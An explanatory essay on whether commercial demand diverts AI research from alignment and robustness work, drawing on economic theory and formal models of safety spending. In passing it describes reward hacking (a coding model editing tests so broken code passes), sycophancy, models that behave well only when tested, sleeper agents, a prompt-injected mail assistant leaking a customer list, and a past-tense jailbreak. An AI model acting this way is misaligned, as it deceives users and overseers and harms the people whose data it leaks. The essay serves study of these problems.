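# Does commercial demand steer AI research away from alignment and robustness work?

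## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Private companies carry out much of today's AI research, and they pay for it with money from customers or from investors who expect customers to bring in revenue. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and robustness research aims to keep them doing it in difficult conditions. Researchers, executives and economists disagree about whether the need to sell products pulls effort away from this work or towards it. The answer depends largely on which failures customers notice. A coding assistant that ignores its instructions loses customers quickly, because a programmer who asks for one function and gets changes to six files can cancel the subscription that afternoon. But an assistant that behaves well only when someone is testing it may lose no customers, because its users see nothing wrong.

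### Demand, technology and the direction of research

The idea that markets steer invention is older than the AI industry. *Demand pull* is the view that expected sales determine which inventions people make, and *technology push* is the view that advances in science and technique determine them. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued for demand pull in the 1950s and 1960s, using patent counts. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, traces the theory to two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread, flexible and responsive to profit. The second is that a larger market draws more inventive effort, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people work in it who might happen on a problem worth solving. Schmookler accepted that richer science gives chemical and electronics firms an advantage at inventing, but he thought that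 science could serve many uses and that demand determined which ones firms pursued. Several studies of individual firms also concluded that demand was the dominant influence, and people debating government policy quoted them widely. Mowery and Rosenberg critically reviewed those studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*.

The contrast matters for AI because a shortage of alignment research has two possible explanations. Customers may not pay for it, or researchers may lack ideas that work, in which case more demand would help little. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or explain why a system produces a particular output.

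The *direction of research* means which problems research effort goes to, as distinct from how much effort there is. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, ten of them on alignment, and its sales allow it to grow to 1,000 researchers, with 60 on alignment. Alignment work has grown sixfold, but its share has fallen from 10% to 6%. Whether demand has drawn research away from alignment depends on the comparison. Alignment has 50 more researchers than it would have had without the sales, but 40 fewer than if the laboratory had grown and kept its old proportions. Economists tend to prefer a third comparison, with the mix of research that would leave society as a whole best off. This is the comparison that matters for policy, though the best mix can't be worked out from staffing figures.

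### Alignment and robustness

*Alignment* is work to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. That last condition makes the commercial question hard, because customers can reward only conduct that somebody observes at some point. Bengio and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society at large. The choice of definition affects the answer, because customers have an obvious reason to pay for a system that follows their own intentions and much less reason to pay for one that puts society's intentions above theirs. For example, a model that helps a fraudster write better phishing emails follows its user's intentions but not society's.

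*Sycophancy* is an alignment failure in which a model tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Reward hacking* is another, in which a model scores well on a task's grading without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes them.

*Robustness* is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, changed or hostile. Even a simple change to an input can make a system fail. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

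### What buyers see and who bears the harm

A *hidden quality* is a property that buyers cannot judge before purchase and often cannot judge afterwards. Economists call it a credence quality. Car repair is a standard example, because a driver who pays for a new part seldom knows whether the old one needed replacing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI with a simulated market. Each system in it has two features, accuracy, which outside tests can measure, and the ability to cope with new cases, which depends on the quality of the system's data. Good systems are strong in both. Some bad systems match them on measured accuracy and fall short only on data, so a buyer who consults a benchmark (a standardised test) cannot tell them apart. All systems sell at the same price.

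Firms have less reason to improve quality when buyers cannot tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a good system is worth 10 to a buyer, a bad one does 10 in damage, and three systems in ten are bad. The buyer expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and will pay no more than 4 for any system. A firm that spent money on better data therefore gets the same price as one that did not.

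An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a sale, so the price doesn't reflect it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that let people make sexual images of someone without their consent. The person in the picture suffers the psychological and social harm, and the developer's costs don't include it.

Better information can solve the problem of hidden quality, but it doesn't solve an externality by itself, because a buyer may see the harm to strangers and still not pay to prevent it. We therefore place each property on a grid with two axes: whether the buyer can see it, and whether the buyer or someone else bears the harm when it is missing.

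| | The buyer bears the harm | Someone else bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can see the property** | Following instructions | Refusing to help with misuse that harms third parties |
| **The buyer cannot see the property** | Resisting prompt injection that leaks the buyer's data unnoticed | Having no misaligned goals of a kind that tests fail to reveal |

Instruction-following is the easy case for markets. The customer sees the failure, suffers from it and can leave.

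*Prompt injection* means hostile instructions placed in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. For example, an assistant that handles a company's incoming mail might receive an email telling it to forward the customer list to an outside address. If it obeys but keeps answering the mail competently, the company may not find out for months. The company would have paid for protection, but it has no good way to tell which product offers it.

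With misuse the difficulty is one of motive. Anyone can check whether a model will draft a scam letter, but the person who asks for the letter is not its victim, and some buyers will prefer the model that agrees. Goals that tests do not reveal combine both difficulties, and here ordinary demand gives a developer the least reason to spend. (The buyer could well be among those harmed. What puts the case in this cell is that most of the damage might fall on people who never bought anything.)

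Some properties fall into more than one category. A reader can see the flattery in a sycophantic answer, and may enjoy it, but cannot see the inaccuracy that came with it.

A property can also change cells, and much of the argument about AI companies depends on how readily this happens. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares self-driving cars with social media. When a car crashes, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the first largely explains the second. Harm from the algorithms that choose what people see on social media is extremely hard to attribute, the research remains contested, and market pressure did much less. So an incident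 makes a property visible only where people can connect the harm to the product.

Movement along the other axis usually requires law or custom. The same essay notes that in the early decades of the automobile, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Liability rules can make the firms that made or used a product pay for the harm it causes, which gives them a reason to avoid harming strangers. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is unclear whether existing law does this for AI, partly because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

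Tests are the other way to make a property visible, but they can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A buyer who trusted the scores would have thought the models' reliability was visible when it was hidden.

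### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that commerce leads to the neglect of alignment research usually combine three claims: that demand steers research, that buyers do not see or do not bear the relevant harms, and that public money can correct the result. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If demand steers research and buyers see and bear the harms, demand will steer research towards alignment. If demand has little influence on research, any neglect of alignment must have another cause, and better-informed customers would not fix it.

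The claim that commercial demand steers research is a causal one. Evidence against it would be a market that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to science while the mix of research stayed the same, or laboratories without customers choosing the same problems, in the same proportions, as laboratories with many. A correlation between sales and research topics is weak evidence of steering, because a technical advance can produce both. For example, once models could write usable code, both a market for coding assistants and a new set of research problems appeared, so the market can't be credited with all the research that followed.

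"Safety" covers properties that differ in whether buyers see and bear the harm, so each needs its own assessment. Two findings would count against the claim: that customers can tell a more robust product from a less robust one and pay extra for it, or that companies regularly lose money after their products hurt outsiders. Demand weakens if buyers either don't see the harm or don't care about it, so a critic has to rule out both.

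The claim about public money is the one most often taken for granted. It would be false if grants led companies or charities to spend correspondingly less (*crowding out*), if researchers took the money and relabelled what they were already doing, or if they made real discoveries that no developer adopted. Access is a further obstacle in AI. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A grant that would fund a laboratory in another field might not pay for one experiment at the scale where the problem appears. Bengio and colleagues also note that leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can study.

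### The two main positions

Bengio and colleagues argue that, because of market failures, the effort companies find worthwhile to put into reducing AI risks may be less than would be best for society. Private firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many of the potential harms fall on third parties. Competition makes this worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues base this argument on incentives and do not estimate how large the shortfall is. They mention research only as one of several things a company might underfund.

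*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion about one part of the industry. It distinguishes the *provider*, which trains an AI model and sells access to it, from the *downstream firms* that build products on it. It finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of that work. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

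The opposing view is that businesses buying AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) will pay for alignment because an unreliable agent is useless to them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that "businesses value trust and reliability" in an article by Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Amodei has a product to sell, but *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, which comes from outside the large laboratories, also predicts that reliable and aligned systems will end up the most in demand. Buyers do seem to be wary. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75%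 in July to 56% in August, though such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who answered.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?* goes further and argues that alignment could become the main constraint on selling advanced AI, because governments, the press and company boards would not tolerate the release of a system that might go badly wrong. This pressure is as much political as commercial. A reader named Akash replied that firms will solve the safety problems they must solve to sell their products, leave the more speculative ones, and may come to believe in systems that "merely appear to be safe". *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, which is otherwise optimistic about profitable safety work, gives the example of a company that cares only about how a model behaves in situations like those in its training. Such a company has no need to look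 for sleeper agents, which are models that act normally until a trigger changes their behaviour.

The two camps largely agree about instruction-following. They disagree about the bottom row of the grid, and about whether ordinary commercial caution will reveal what is in it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it largely will, because organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably on less critical work. They also regard deception by a model as an engineering problem that developers can handle during development and deployment. Screening a system on less critical work depends on its behaviour there predicting its behaviour on consequential work. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which weakens that inference, though they also caution that behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over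 to deployment.

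## Economic theory of what markets research and what they leave out

Economists have argued since about 1960 that private companies do too little research. That argument is mainly about the total amount of research, and economists needed further theory to explain why markets might favour one kind over another.

### Knowledge that firms cannot keep

Richard Nelson argued in a 1959 paper that markets underinvest in basic science, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made the same argument about invention in general. A company that pays for research can't easily keep others from using the knowledge it produces. In Arrow's example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists high heat. The discoverer would get the full reward only if everyone who used the metal for that reason paid, along with any inventor who heard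 the result and went on to test chemically related metals. No workable patent law could secure all those payments, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay.

Arrow adds two more reasons for underinvestment. Research is risky, and companies can't insure themselves against failure, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. Letting one more person use a discovery costs nothing, so the ideal price is zero, but then nobody would have a reason to pay for the research.

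Competition can also produce too much research. In *Innovation*, Bryan and Williams describe companies racing each other to the same discovery, or taking a rival's customers without making anyone much better off. For example, a heart drug slightly better than the existing ones might capture nearly the whole market. Even so, Bryan and Williams cite an estimate that society's return on research is at least twice the private return.

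All this applies equally to alignment and other research. If one AI laboratory finds a way to make its models less sycophantic and another finds a way to make its models faster, rivals can copy both, so Arrow's argument implies that both laboratories do too little research. It implies a shortage of alignment work relative to other work only if alignment findings are easier to copy or riskier to look for.

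Arrow suggests that underinvestment should be worst in basic research, whose value is hard to guess because it is useful only as an input to other research. Some alignment research fits that description, such as attempts to understand what happens inside a model, but so does much of the work that makes models more capable.

The other hint, which Arrow calls tentative, is a bias against major inventions. Suppose a product costs 60 to make, competition holds its price at 60, and buyers take 100 − p units at price p. An inventor who cuts the cost to 50 can charge manufacturers a royalty of 10 per unit. The price stays at 60, buyers still take 40 units, and the inventor collects 400, which is the entire gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to 10 earns the most by charging a royalty of 45, which lowers the price to 55. Buyers then take 45 units and the inventor collects 2,025, but buyers also gain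 about 212 from the lower price. The inventor of the bigger improvement therefore collects only about 90% of the total gain. An effect like this would discourage ambitious research of every kind, not just in alignment.

*Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) rejects the 1959 paper's assumption that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. Most modern science, including university science, belongs to fields that exist to solve practical problems, and Nelson counts computer science among them. Basic research in computing may therefore follow practical demand even where nobody sells the result. Nelson also objects to explaining universities purely as a response to market failure, because universities won't necessarily do well at research that companies do badly.

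### A model of direction

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, takes a position between trusting the market to allocate research and asking governments to pick winners. He assumes that companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, then asks what could systematically steer their research in the wrong direction.

The model has two technologies, such as clean and dirty energy, or the prevention and cure of disease. A fixed number of scientists each choose one to work on. Scientists own what they invent and earn the profits, so they choose the field where an invention will earn more. Earnings depend on the size of the market and on the *markup*, the margin by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Less efficient imitators can make every product, which limits what the inventor can charge. As scientists move into a field, its products become more plentiful and their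 price falls, until inventions in the two fields pay equally well. The market's mix is the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 at that point.

Acemoglu then imagines a planner who can move scientists between the fields but can't change prices. The planner counts everything the economy produces, whoever earns the income from it, and also counts harm to outsiders. Dividing the planner's mix by the market's mix gives this ratio:

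[ (m2/m1)^−1 × (1 + m2)/(1 + m1) × (1 − t2)/(1 − t1) ]^(s/(1 − ds))

Here m is the markup. External harm, t, is measured as a share of the output that an improvement adds, so t = 0.1 means the improvement harms outsiders by a tenth of the value of the extra output. A negative t is a benefit to outsiders. The elasticity of substitution, s, describes how easily one technology can replace the other. Strictly, it refers to the specialised workers that each technology uses, but it is above 1 exactly when the products are good substitutes. Path dependence, d, is how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier. If the ratio is 1, the market's research mix is right, and if it is below 1, the market does too much research on technology 2.

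At a markup of 40%, about 29 cents of every dollar customers pay is profit, and at 20%, about 17 cents is. Scientists compare the 29 cents with the 17 cents, while the planner cares about the whole dollar in both cases.

Market size does not appear in the formula because it affects the market's mix and the planner's mix in the same way. In this model, then, demand can strongly steer research without distorting it, and the errors come from markups and from effects on outsiders. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson 1959) had already described perceived profit as a strong motive for invention, with the state of science affecting the cost. The productivity of scientists in each field also cancels out of the formula. If alignment research is scarce because nobody has promising ideas, it is scarce in the planner's mix too, so its scarcity is not a market error.

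As an illustration, suppose technology 2 has a markup of 0.4 and an external harm of 0.1, while technology 1 has a markup of 0.2 and benefits outsiders, so t1 = −0.2. Let s = 1.5 and d = 0.3. The markup terms come to 0.5 × 1.167 = 0.583, and the external term is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Their product is 0.4375. Raising it to the exponent 1.5/(1 − 0.45) = 2.73 gives about 0.10, so the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 in the best mix would be about a tenth of the market's ratio. Markups alone would give about 0.23, and externalities alone about 0.46.

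The market's error in allocating scientists is smaller than its error in technology, because each field benefits from having more scientists. In the one-period version of the model, if the market put 83 of every 100 scientists on technology 2, the planner would put about 50 there.

Much of the distortion in this example comes from the exponent, which depends on s. If s were 0.8 with everything else the same, the ratio would be 0.42 instead of 0.10. Optimists about commercial demand for AI are in effect claiming that s is low. If a capable model is worth little until it is also reliable, capability and reliability are poor substitutes, and a shortage of reliability will raise its price and draw researchers in, though only if customers notice the shortage. Aschenbrenner's claim that alignment could become the main constraint on selling advanced AI is a strong version of the optimists' view.

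The formula holds only when ds is below 1 (it is 0.45 in the example). Falling prices push scientists back towards the neglected field, while path dependence pulls them towards the field that is already ahead. When ds is above 1, path dependence is stronger, so all the scientists end up in one field and there is no stable mix to compare.

Acemoglu also warns that t, the formula's measure of external harm, depends on prices, which would change if the mix of technologies did. The calculation holds t1 and t2 fixed, which is a fair approximation when distortions are small. A ratio of 0.10 is not a small distortion, so the example shows the direction of the market's error more reliably than its size.

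Acemoglu estimates the ratio for health care, energy and automation. Health care is the closest to alignment because it compares prevention with cure. Using the accounts of American health companies, he puts markups at 46% for prevention and 170% for cures. One melanoma drug that extends life by about four months, for example, cost $120,000 for four doses. He estimates the ratio at 0.43 to 0.45 and the loss at 5% or 6% of health care consumption. He had no detailed data separating preventive from curative inventions, so he took the values of s and d from research on individual diseases, and he calls the results suggestive.

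The energy estimates show how much the result can depend on t. If the calculation includes only the damage that carbon emissions do within the United States, t2 is 0.13 and the ratio is 0.44 or 0.57, depending on the data. If it includes damage worldwide, t2 is 0.94 and the planner would almost stop research on fossil fuels. This problem would be worse if the formula were applied to AI, because people disagree about whether misaligned systems will be a nuisance or a catastrophe, and the result would depend mostly on which view was assumed.

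### Qualities that earn no premium

Acemoglu takes markups as given. Older work on hidden quality helps to explain why some improvements earn almost nothing.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagines used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at no more than three quarters of that price, so nobody trades.

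Unlike the car owners in this example, an AI developer decides how much to spend on quality. But Akerlof also makes the more general point that when buyers judge by an average, the return on good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who provides it. A company that makes its models more honest in ways no customer can check may therefore raise confidence in AI products generally, including its rivals'.

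Buyers usually discover a used car's faults within months, but not those of a product with a credence quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for such products. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists now use the term in two ways. Some apply it to services like car repair, where customers don't know what they need but can tell afterwards whether the car starts. Others apply it to goods like dolphin-friendly tuna, where customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Hidden alignment is much more like the tuna, because a business may know that it wants a model that behaves the same when nobody is checking, but have no way to tell whether it has one.

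Markets can undersupply quality even when every customer can see it. Spence analysed this problem in 1975. A company with some power over its price must think about the customers who are close to leaving, and it learns little from prices about how much the others value quality. Suppose an AI product has 100 potential customers and serving them costs nothing. Sixty would pay up to 30 for the basic version and up to 32 for a more robust one. The other forty would pay up to 20 for either. The company earns the most by charging everyone 20, which brings in 2,000. If it added robustness and charged 32, only the sixty would buy, and it would bring in 1,920. So the company won't add robustness even if that costs only 50, although its customers value it at 120.

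The same logic can favour robustness if the customers most likely to leave are cautious banks and hospitals. The company might then spend more on robustness than its customers as a whole would want. It could also sell two versions, priced at 20 and 22, and collect the 120. Both outcomes depend on customers being able to tell a robust product from an ordinary one.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem inside organisations in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on whatever the test leaves out. It can be better to pay a flat salary. An AI company that promotes researchers for benchmark gains risks drawing effort away from alignment. Even if the company also rewards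 alignment work, researchers may concentrate on the parts that can be measured.

These theories fit into Acemoglu's formula, although this is an inference that Acemoglu does not make. If customers can't detect an improvement, they pay nothing extra for it, so the company earns roughly what it would from a product with a markup near zero. If technology 1 in the earlier example without externalities is alignment and technology 2 is features that customers notice, a markup of 0.2 on alignment gives the ratio of 0.23 found earlier. The ratio falls to about 0.04 at a markup of 0.1 and to below 0.01 at 0.05. As the markup approaches zero, the market does almost no alignment research.

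These figures exaggerate the problem in at least one respect. Acemoglu's two technologies go into separate products with separate prices, but a customer buys a model's capability and alignment together at a single price, and managers can choose to spend the money on alignment. The inference concerns how much revenue further alignment work would add, and a company with comfortable margins can afford to do some that adds none.

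### Reputation, warranties, certification and liability

One reply economists give to the pessimistic view of hidden quality is that companies protect their reputations. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examine how the value of repeat sales can lead a company to keep its promises without a court enforcing them. Suppose that skipping a safety programme would save a company 30 and that it would lose 100 in future sales if customers found out. A company that cared only about profit would keep the programme if the chance of discovery were above 30%. Customers would almost certainly notice poor instruction-following, but the chance that they would discover a goal the model reveals only in rare circumstances could be very low until it had caused harm.

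Later theory is less hopeful about credence goods. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and finds that no equilibrium is free of fraud.

Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, finds a larger role for competition. In this model, sellers all charge the same fixed price and choose the quality of their product. Buyers see only a noisy signal of each product's quality, and they buy either the product with the best signal or nothing. A seller that cuts quality is less likely to have the best signal, and this risk matters more when it has more rivals. If the signals are informative enough, adding sellers makes buyers more willing to trust the signals and eventually raises quality too. But if the signals are too noisy, nobody trades, no matter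 how many sellers there are.

Benchmarks signal a model's quality to buyers, and for everyday reliability they may be good enough for competition to work. They are much worse signals of hidden goals, since a model that recognises a test can score well whatever it would do elsewhere. The AI market wouldn't shut down in that case, because customers would keep buying for the qualities they can see, but developers wouldn't be rewarded for improving the hidden ones.

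Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller. A warranty for an AI agent could restore the seller's incentive to make it robust against failures that the customer can prove. The warranty would not cover a stranger whom the agent harms, because the stranger has no contract with the seller.

Licensing and certification, also on Akerlof's list, can make a hidden quality visible. A trusted certificate would let an aligned model sell for more than a misaligned one, which in Acemoglu's terms raises m1. But the certificate covers only what the certifier can test, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests that effort would move towards the certified properties. Making checks cheaper doesn't always help buyers. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models customers who can pay to verify an expert's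 recommendation, and finds that they gain most when verification has a moderate cost. When it is free, the expert captures the whole benefit of the trade.

The evidence for liability is stronger, at least in the laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 people play buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. The seller found out, chose a minor or a major repair, and charged one of two posted prices. A minor repair to a major problem was worthless. The experimenters varied four conditions:

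- whether sellers had to provide a good enough repair (liability)
- whether they could charge only for the repair they had provided (verifiability)
- whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- whether buyers could choose among several sellers

Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability was crucial, but verifiability had little or no effect and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little, so the market was no more efficient.

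Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to AI. Liability was perfect, because sellers under that condition could not provide too little, whereas a court has to learn of a failure and trace it to someone. Buyers could also tell afterwards whether the repair had worked. If quality stayed hidden, reputation would presumably help even less, and liability would be harder to enforce. Liability is still the only one of these remedies that directly addresses harm to strangers. In Acemoglu's formula, it brings the external harm, t, closer to zero by making a company pay for the damage it does.

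### Prestige among researchers

Researchers respond to the admiration of other researchers as well as to customer demand. Acemoglu points out that a research community may value some breakthroughs more than others because they seem more exciting or do more for a scientist's reputation. He writes that many AI researchers most admire algorithms that match humans at some task, which encourages work on automation over work on tools that help people do their jobs. He traces part of this preference to research approaches from the 1950s and 1960s, before there was much of a market for AI.

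The model can represent a research fashion as a mistaken belief about how productive each field is. If scientists think technology 2 is more promising than it is, too many of them will work on it, even when markups are equal and nobody outside the market is harmed. Acemoglu does not estimate the size of this effect, because it is hard to tell a fad from justified enthusiasm before the results are known. He also leaves open how such beliefs arise.

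A laboratory that neglects alignment may therefore be responding to what its staff find impressive rather than what its customers buy. In that case, a few admired alignment results might change its priorities a lot, and better-informed customers would change them little. Acemoglu also blames the field's tastes on the influence of dominant companies, which have products to sell, so the two explanations are hard to separate in AI.

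## Models of how much AI companies spend on safety

Acemoglu's formula and the theory of hidden quality could apply to any industry. Other researchers have modelled AI companies directly, and they disagree about whether competition makes companies spend more or less on safety. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what a company gives up by making its systems safer. A business that loses money when its AI system is unsafe can gain on its rivals by making the system safer, but if safety work takes time and the first company to finish takes most of the profit, a company can gain by skipping that work.

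### Safety that saves money

In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that each run a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but now and then it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer. They act in this order:

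1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each downstream firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and N is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's version. The term b is what accidents cost the firm when nobody has added safety data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the data the firm collects and n is the provider's. Because ρ is less than 1, the provider's general data counts for less than data about the firm's own customers. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 16 units of the provider's data count as much as 4 of the firm's.

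The firm adds data until one more unit would save less than it costs, which gives this rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The price of a unit of data is λ, and A is how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. The firm has a target, k_m, for the total amount of safety data, and it buys whatever the provider has not supplied. Suppose β = 1, bA = 100 and λ = 1. The target is then 10. If the provider contributes the equivalent of 4, the firm adds 6, and if the provider contributes 12, the firm adds nothing. (Money from outside the industry could displace a firm's own spending in the same way.)

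By the same formula, if half of all accidents go unnoticed and never reach the firm's accounts, b halves and the target drops from 10 to about 7.1. With β = 1, accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of data, so the firm has about 41% more of them than if it had noticed them all. Accidents that hurt only third parties and never lead to a fine or bad publicity also add nothing to b. Tsoy doesn't calculate these effects, but they follow directly from the formula.

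The first of Tsoy's two main results is that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, but for the industry as a whole those sales mostly just move between firms. Suppose five firms have a target of 10 and their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). The amount that would maximise industry profit is about 6.5. If we also count what customers gain from cheaper and more plentiful products, the best amount is about 10.4, which is close to what the firms spend. If the products are more similar (0.8), the best amount including customers' gains is about 9.2, so the firms spend too much.

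In Tsoy's model, each firm's safety target falls as the number of firms grows, because each firm then has less profit to protect.

### What the provider is paid for

Tsoy's second main result is that the provider may spend too little on safety training because it receives only part of the benefit. The training helps every downstream firm at once, but each firm bargains over its fee separately, so nothing makes the firms pay for the extra training they would collectively be willing to fund.

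Suppose that 16 firms pay flat subscriptions, the provider captures half of the gain from each deal, and data costs the provider and the firms the same. If ρ is still 0.5 and the target is still 10, the provider will stop at a contribution worth 4 to each firm, although a contribution worth 8 would be best for the industry. At 4, the provider spends 15 and each firm spends 6, for a total of 111. At 8, the provider spends 63 and each firm spends 2, for a total of 95.

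Every firm reaches its target of 10 in both cases, so the provider's underspending wastes money without making any product less safe. Underspending reduces safety only when the provider's best contribution would exceed the firms' own target. This assumes that firms can do the provider's work themselves, if less efficiently. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation policy, but it can't realistically find out whether the underlying model has goals that tests fail to reveal. Firms probably couldn't make up for a provider's underspending on that kind of alignment work.

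Tsoy finds that AI providers invest less in safety when they charge per token (a small chunk of text) than when they charge a subscription. By contrast, having several providers mainly lowers fees, as long as switching between them is difficult.

In Tsoy's model, liability also doesn't always increase safety spending. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability encourages safety spending by making each avoidable accident more expensive, but it also discourages it by reducing everyone's profits. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

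The model leaves out catastrophes and counts other harms only when they cost one of the companies money. The spending it covers is mostly on data and training, so it describes how thoroughly companies apply methods they already have and is less useful for studying whether they look for new ones. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI system less useful or delays its release, an assumption that models of AI races drop.

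### Rules that make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also models a provider and a downstream firm, but its conclusion about regulation is less reassuring. The provider first raises a product's safety from zero, and the firm can then raise it further. Each company's cost grows with the square of its own improvement. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and the two companies split it in shares they agreed on at the start.

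Suppose the provider and the downstream firm split revenue equally and every constant in the model is 1. Without regulation, each improves safety by 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm, but not the provider, to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the provider can now stop doing safety work. The firm then has to add 0.4 in order to sell, instead of the 0.25 it would otherwise have added, and it still makes a profit of 0.04. The provider's earnings rise to 0.2, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

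Laufer and colleagues use a minimum of 0.49 in their own example, which lowers safety only from 0.5 to 0.49. They prove that some minimum below the unregulated level will lower safety whenever the two companies share revenue and have costs of this form. They also simulate a version with three downstream firms, in which companies can invest in performance as well as safety, and find that a rule that applied only to those firms lowered safety in two of the three products.

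Rules on both companies can work much better. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. A simple promise between the companies wouldn't achieve this, because once the provider had done its part, the firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

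Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs seem to matter most under weak rules. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so a provider that cuts its own work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A weak rule forces the firm to make up the shortfall, which removes the provider's reason not to cut. In Tsoy's model, the firm makes up the shortfall even without a rule, up to its own target, so a rule below that target changes nothing.

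The disagreement is therefore about how downstream firms respond when a provider does less, which researchers could measure. Neither model gives reason to think weak rules are useful. Both assume that safety brings in revenue or reduces costs, so the backfiring result would be different for a property that customers can't see, because an unregulated provider would have done little about it.

### Races in which safety takes time

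*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions cost no money, but they slow the team down. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

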